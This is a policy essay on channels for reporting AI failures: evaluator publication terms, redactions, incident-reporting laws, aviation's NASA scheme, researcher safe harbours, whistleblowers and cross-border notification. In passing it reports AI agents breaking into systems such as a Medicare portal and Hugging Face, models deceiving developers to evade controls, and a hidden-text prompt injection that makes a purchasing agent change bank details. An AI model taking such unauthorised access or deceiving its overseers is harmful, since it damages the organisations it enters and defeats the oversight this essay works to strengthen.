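Hadfield and Clark propose supervising private regulators by results, which works only if someone hears about the failures. Suppose the purchasing agent has a fault that makes it pay twice whenever the bank connection times out. One customer notices and tells the vendor. The other 199 customers use an agent with the same fault, and they could all use the information, as could the vendor's validator, its competitors and any regulator. They will get it only if someone has both permission and a reason to pass it on.

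| Channel | What usually blocks it | What can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Validator to public | Confidentiality terms in the validator's contract | Publication rights agreed before the work starts |
| Developer to regulator | Fear that the report will become evidence, and narrow definitions of an incident | Legal deadlines, and limits on how regulators can use a report |
| Outside researcher to developer | Terms of service that forbid probing, or nobody to send the report to | A promise not to sue or suspend the researcher, and a disclosure programme |
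| Employee to regulator | Confidentiality agreements and fear of dismissal | Whistleblower laws |
| Developer to competitor | Trade secrets and competition law | A legal exemption or a neutral intermediary |
| Government to government | Mistrust, and no duty to tell | A standing channel with agreed triggers |

### What a validator may publish

Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted in a September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). His remedy was to let embedded evaluators publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. He wrote that the company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable (Infobae, *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que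 renunció*, 2026). Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

The private negotiations seem to have gone differently. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

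Both companies have since agreed terms with evaluators. Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October, and NDTV summarises them. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blogger thezvi quotes the announcements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Apollo's covers publication in the most detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
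|---|---|---|
| Does the company approve the report? | No, though it does for evaluators in its lowest tier | OpenAI says it does not seek approval over full reports |
| What can it redact? | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Can it redact a finding for being unfavourable? | No, according to Amodei's essay | No |
| Can the evaluator object in public? | Yes, without revealing what the company withheld | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

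These terms are fairly similar, but Apollo's include an extra rule about conversations with staff. If an engineer tells Apollo, for example, that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it may also keep a true statement from the person who knows most out of the report.

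OpenAI's other assessors have different terms. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests, but thezvi reports that it cannot share results with the public about internal-only models, which outsiders know least about. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which is closer to supplementing the developer's staff than to validating its claims. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to a company dictating different terms to each assessor. Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI, but the objection is fair, because a reader has to check each agreement before knowing what it means when a report leaves something out.

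In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI responded to criticism by pointing out that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. Until standards exist, the contract between a company and its evaluator sets the terms. One contract that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". In a public letter, evaluators have asked for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

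### Redactions and careful wording

An evaluator who has seen the full text of a report can tell readers whether the redacted parts matter. METR (2025) received the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage and judged the redactions justified on balance. In its March review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again had the unredacted version and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope.

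METR has also published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states that the report does not adequately support that conclusion. This is good evidence that an evaluator can disagree with a developer in public and still be invited back, at least by Anthropic.

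Redaction rules don't govern how a company words the text it publishes. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence wasn't false, and it contained no redaction for METR to challenge. Evaluators therefore need the right to comment on a company's public summary as well as on its redactions.

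### From draft to published report

Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. They would also let an auditor publish a redacted version while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, gets the whole report. An opinion piece in the Financial Express adds that an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to withhold, and that the report should record any serious disagreement. For the purchasing agent, these suggestions could become five steps:

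1. The contract lists what the vendor may ask to withhold, such as details of an attack that still works, customers' data and named trade secrets.
2. The vendor gets ten working days to challenge facts in the draft, with evidence. The validator decides, and keeps a list of every change it makes.
3. An outside security specialist rules on each requested redaction within five working days. Each gap in the public version carries a reason and, if possible, an end date.
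4. A vendor that still disagrees can add a reply of up to one page.
5. The validator publishes on the agreed date, whether or not the vendor has replied. The full version goes to the vendor's board.

Suppose the draft states that the agent paid 6 of 300 forged invoices because its filter ignores text inside images. The vendor replies that in two of the six cases the tester had put the false account on the approved list by mistake. The validator confirms this in the logs, removes those two invoices and changes the result to 4 of 298. The vendor also asks to withhold the detail about images until it has repaired the filter, and the specialist agrees to 30 days. Finally, the vendor asks to replace "4 of 298" with "resistant to most forgeries". The validator refuses, and the vendor argues for its wording in the reply.

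The list of changes is included because developers can press for edits that redaction rules don't cover. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They say that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. Such edits can make a report clearer or just milder, and readers can't tell which without seeing what changed.

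This full procedure would be excessive for a two-day check of payment limits. For a small job, the vendor and the validator could drop the outside specialist and agree on a fixed list of things to withhold.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

A validator sees an agent for a few weeks, so most serious failures will come to light at the developer or at a customer. Three laws set deadlines for telling a government about them:

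| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services (people in imminent danger: a suitable authority, such as the police) |
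| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same events | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights | Without undue delay; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office |
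| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The authority in the country where it happened |

California sets a high threshold for incident reporting. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its clause on deception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that escapes its developer's control but harms nobody may therefore never be reported. Governor Newsom asked his experts to consider closing this gap.

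None of these rules would require the purchasing agent's vendor to report the duplicate payments. The vendor trained no frontier model, the agent is probably not high-risk in the EU, and paying $20,000 twice is not a catastrophe. The duty to report therefore has to come from the customers' contracts. A useful clause would require the vendor to tell every customer within 72 hours about any payment error that could also affect them.

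A legal deadline doesn't guarantee a candid report either. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and worries that companies will submit one document to satisfy the law and work from another. Companies can also mix interpretation into their accounts of incidents. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic whose complaints are listed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects to a letter in which the company told Congress that its agents' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Calvin says Anthropic later walked this back. An incident form should first record what the agent did, when and to whom, with a separate box for the company's explanation.

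### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how these deadlines would apply. An AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The developer learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent gained access.

None of the rules above governed that notice to Australia. If they had applied, and the access had counted as an incident, the deadline would have depended on the day in August when the developer found out:

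| Rule | Would the access have counted? | Deadline if the developer learned on 1 August | Deadline if it learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not, unless it injured someone or involved the kind of deception described above | 16 August | 15 September |
| RAISE Act | Probably not, for the same reasons | 4 August | 3 September |
| EU code of practice, serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly | 6 August | 5 September |

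A report on 10 September would have been on time in California only if the developer had learned of the access on or after 26 August. It would have been late under the New York rule and the EU code whichever day in August the developer learned of the access. The New York calculation assumes that the developer determined what had happened on the day it learned of the access, and a company that took two weeks to investigate first could argue that the reporting period started later. If the access had seriously harmed patients' privacy but was not a serious cybersecurity breach, the EU code would have allowed 15 days.

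The developer knew nothing for at least the first 44 of the 84 days. All of these deadlines run from discovery, so a tighter one would not have shortened that part of the delay. Better monitoring might have shortened it, as might a duty to search old logs after a similar incident elsewhere, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face break-in.

The reports would also have gone to authorities in Sacramento, New York or Brussels. None of these rules requires a developer to tell an organisation that the developer's agent has entered its system. Australia's own privacy law requires the organisation that held the data to report a breach, but it can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. The simplest fix would be to require developers to tell the affected organisation within 72 hours, whatever country it is in and whether or not anyone was hurt.

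### Why people who know about a fault keep quiet

Suppose the purchasing agent's vendor expects to lose $400,000 in refunds and cancelled contracts if it tells all 200 customers about the duplicate payments. If it says nothing, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out, and the lawsuits would then cost $1 million. Silence costs $200,000 on average, half as much as honesty. In general, reporting is cheaper only when

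cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost of being caught.

With these numbers, the vendor would do better to report if the chance of discovery rose above 40%, if being caught cost more than $2 million, or if reporting cost less than $200,000. Audits and whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery, while investigations and fines raise the cost of being caught. But if the vendor's own report can trigger a fine, reporting also becomes more expensive. A $500,000 fine that applied whether the vendor reported the fault or was caught hiding it would raise the cost of reporting to $900,000 but the expected cost of silence to only $300,000, increasing the incentive to hide the fault.

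The engineer who wrote the payment software faces a smaller version of the same choice. If the company usually tries to find out who made a mistake, she will be tempted to repair the code quietly. If she does, the vendor never learns that it should check for past duplicate payments.

SB 53 makes reporting incidents less risky for developers by exempting the reports from California's public records law, so a journalist or a customer's lawyer can't get them through a records request. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised yearly summary. The public may therefore learn of an incident more than a year after it happened, without the details a buyer would need to recognise the product.

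### How aviation separates learning from punishment

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn other airlines' pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots had little reason to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over the reports under the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller describes what went wrong. NASA's analysts remove whatever would identify the person, put the report in a public database, and send out an alert if it reveals a hazard. The reporter gets a stamped slip as proof of filing.

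FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. The agency can still learn of a violation in some other way. It will then record the violation but waive the penalty, provided that the reporter meets four conditions:

| Condition in aviation | A version for the purchasing agent's vendor |
|---|---|
| The violation was inadvertent | Nobody knew that the agent retried payments after a timeout |
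| It involved no crime, accident or lack of competence | The vendor did not conceal losses, and customers got their money back |
| The FAA has found no violation by this person in the past five years | No regulator has penalised the vendor in the past five years |
| The person reported within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it | The same |

A scheme like this has limits even in aviation. People choose whether to report, so a rise in near-miss reports may mean more danger or just more willingness to report, and nobody can calculate an accident rate from them. NASA can warn people about a hazard but cannot make anyone remove it. The scheme also works alongside a compulsory system, in which airlines must report accidents and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates them in public, although the Board's reports are not admissible in lawsuits for damages.

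Anonymity would be much harder to achieve for frontier AI because there are so few developers. If a report described about 1,200 agents attacking a company that hosts AI models, readers would know which developer was involved even if its name were removed. Anonymity would be easier for business agents because they have many vendors. A neutral body could warn that "a payment agent paid twice after a bank timeout" without identifying the vendor, and every other vendor could immediately test for that fault.

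### The case for accountability

Waiving penalties for companies that report mistakes could reward carelessness in a way that waiving them for pilots does not. A pilot is in the aircraft when the mistake happens and so has a strong reason to want the hazard removed, whereas a vendor can profit from releasing an agent too early while its customers bear the losses. People who have lost money also need the facts to claim it back, and they can't get the vendor's name from a confidential database.

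Those who share information voluntarily also choose what to reveal. A regulator with legal powers can demand the messages in which staff discussed a fault, including those nobody wanted to share. One such regulator is the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. An FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Company lawyers will probably respond to such an investigation by advising staff to write less down and to send incident reports through the legal department, where privilege may protect them.

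Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the FTC's investigation was under way before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so it should not be treated as a punishment for openness. Still, a developer deciding today whether to disclose another incident knows that the FTC may read whatever it publishes.

Aviation rules protect the report but leave the event open to investigation. A similar rule for AI agents would stop a regulator from using a prompt and honest report as evidence against the company that filed it, but the regulator could still establish the same facts from logs and witnesses. The protection would not cover failures that were deliberate, repeated or reported late, and customers would keep their right to compensation. Brundage and colleagues ask for similar safe harbours for auditors and researchers, which would protect good-faith work without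 leaving a gap in liability. Protecting only the report would reduce a vendor's risk in reporting by less than full immunity would, but the vendor could not escape liability just by filing a report.

### Outside researchers who find a flaw

Researchers who break an agent without the provider's invitation face more risk than hired validators. Most providers' terms of service forbid attempts to get around safeguards. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that this discourages researchers, who risk losing their accounts or being sued. They asked companies for a legal commitment not to sue people who do good-faith safety research and follow the rules for disclosing what they find, and a technical commitment not to suspend those people's accounts. The technical commitment would include an independent way to approve researchers or hear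 appeals, so that the company is not the only judge of who counts as a researcher.

Many researchers would not know where to send a finding. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind contrasted AI with ordinary software, where testers have settled rules about whom to tell and when. A flaw in a model that many companies rent affects all of them, and it's unclear whom to tell first. Harley Geiger, a lawyer, added that existing legal protection covers security testing but does not clearly cover research into bias or harmful output.

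A researcher might find that white text on a white background makes the purchasing agent change a supplier's bank details. The vendor can add a filter, and the model's developer may be able to train the weakness away, but twenty other vendors that use the same model may be just as exposed. Telling only the first vendor would leave the others vulnerable, while publishing the finding immediately would also show fraudsters how to exploit it.

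*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports of more than security bugs, and a coordination centre that passes each report to every company the flaw may affect. If a researcher found that an invoice could trick an AI agent, they would submit the invoice, the model's version and how often the trick worked. The centre would alert the developer and the vendors, set a publication date (90 days is common in software) and publish on that date even if some of them had done nothing.

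Companies have adopted parts of this. In October 2025 Google opened a reward programme for AI flaws that pays for reports of "rogue actions", in which an attacker makes a Google AI product do something harmful to a user's account or data. The programme excludes jailbreaks and other problems with what a model writes. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such programmes for other companies, published a safe harbour for good-faith AI research. Clients that adopt it promise to treat the research as authorised and not to take legal action. Companies are still adopting these measures one at a time, and the general coordination centre that Longpre and colleagues describe would need funding from companies that compete with one another.

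A company can waive only its own rights, so the purchasing agent's vendor could promise not to sue the researcher but couldn't give her permission to test a customer's bank. The vendor could reasonably require her to use her own accounts, stop once she has demonstrated the flaw, copy nobody's data and report promptly. These conditions would also make it harder for a thief to claim afterwards that he was doing research.

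Some questions, such as how often people let an agent act without checking it, can be studied without trying to break the system, but access to data is an obstacle. In a pilot run by Anthropic, three outside institutions designed and carried out their own studies of Claude usage through the same privacy-preserving tool that Anthropic's own teams use. Anthropic still decides who takes part.

### Employees

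An employee may know that a test never happened, or that a manager overruled a warning. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made the report monthly updates on their response.

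The protection covers only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who overhears something has to rely on more general laws. It also covers only disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate, so telling an embedded evaluator from METR or Apollo isn't protected.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face report. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but warns that they may discourage others. All three researchers criticised the November terms for assessors. They may have a grievance against their former employer, but they also know from experience how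 it handles such collaborations.

Outside evaluators will learn much less from a developer's staff if employees can be fired for speaking to them. Legislators could fix this by adding accredited validators to the list of people to whom whistleblowers can make protected disclosures. A company could act sooner by stating in writing that employees may answer an evaluator's questions, and by letting the evaluator report any retaliation.

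The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has a confidential reporting tool. The directive protects people who report in a work-related context, including contractors and former staff. It could help a tester at a subcontractor who finds that a company has ignored the subcontractor's results.

### Sharing with competitors

Competing developers can share safety findings voluntarily. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own tests on each other's public models and published the results (PYMNTS, *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*). Each relaxed some external safeguards for the tests. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. Both companies had released newer models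 by the time the results came out, so the exercise was more useful as a precedent than as a guide for buyers.

US competition law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Warning a rival about a new kind of forged invoice is unlikely to violate that law. Lawyers still worry, because a meeting about safety can turn to prices or release dates. An agreement to slow development is far riskier, since it limits what customers can buy. Amodei calls such coordination legally challenging, and Infobae reports that he wants the US government to grant an antitrust exemption for it.

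Companies could share much useful information without a new antitrust exemption if they kept to technical facts about attacks and failures and did not discuss prices, customers or release plans. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an information-sharing agreement. Companies that want more certainty can describe a plan to the US Justice Department and ask whether it would object.

A validator can also pass lessons between competing developers. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's explanation that it wrote a private report for each company and one public report. The companies approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report, but had no editorial control. Each company could therefore learn about weaknesses common to the industry without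 seeing its rivals' confidential information.

Reuters reports that developers have considered barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks less likely, but it would also prevent an evaluator from noticing that two companies have the same fault. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, it would also reduce the number of companies that can be examined. A better compromise seems to be for an evaluation organisation to assign a separate team to each company and let the teams share only the general form of a failure.

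### Between governments

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China (Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). The US calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

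A channel like this could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If agents from an American company broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a test that went wrong, Beijing might well take it for a deliberate attack. A prompt message giving the time, the addresses involved and how to stop the agents would make that less likely. China would still have to believe the message, and Washington would have to hear from the company first. SB 53 might not require the company to report the incident, and a report to California's emergency office would not automatically reach the people who run the channel.

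The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which governments agreed within months of the Chernobyl disaster, offers a model. If an accident releases radioactive material that could affect other countries, the country responsible must notify them and say when and where it happened. Other countries can detect radiation themselves, as Swedish monitors did after Chernobyl, but an agent that accesses a foreign computer may leave only a few lines in a log. An agreement on AI incidents would therefore need a trigger that doesn't depend on visible harm, such as any unauthorised access by an agent to a government system abroad. A channel between the United States and China would not have helped Australia, which would need a similar promise of notification from the United States or directly from the developers.
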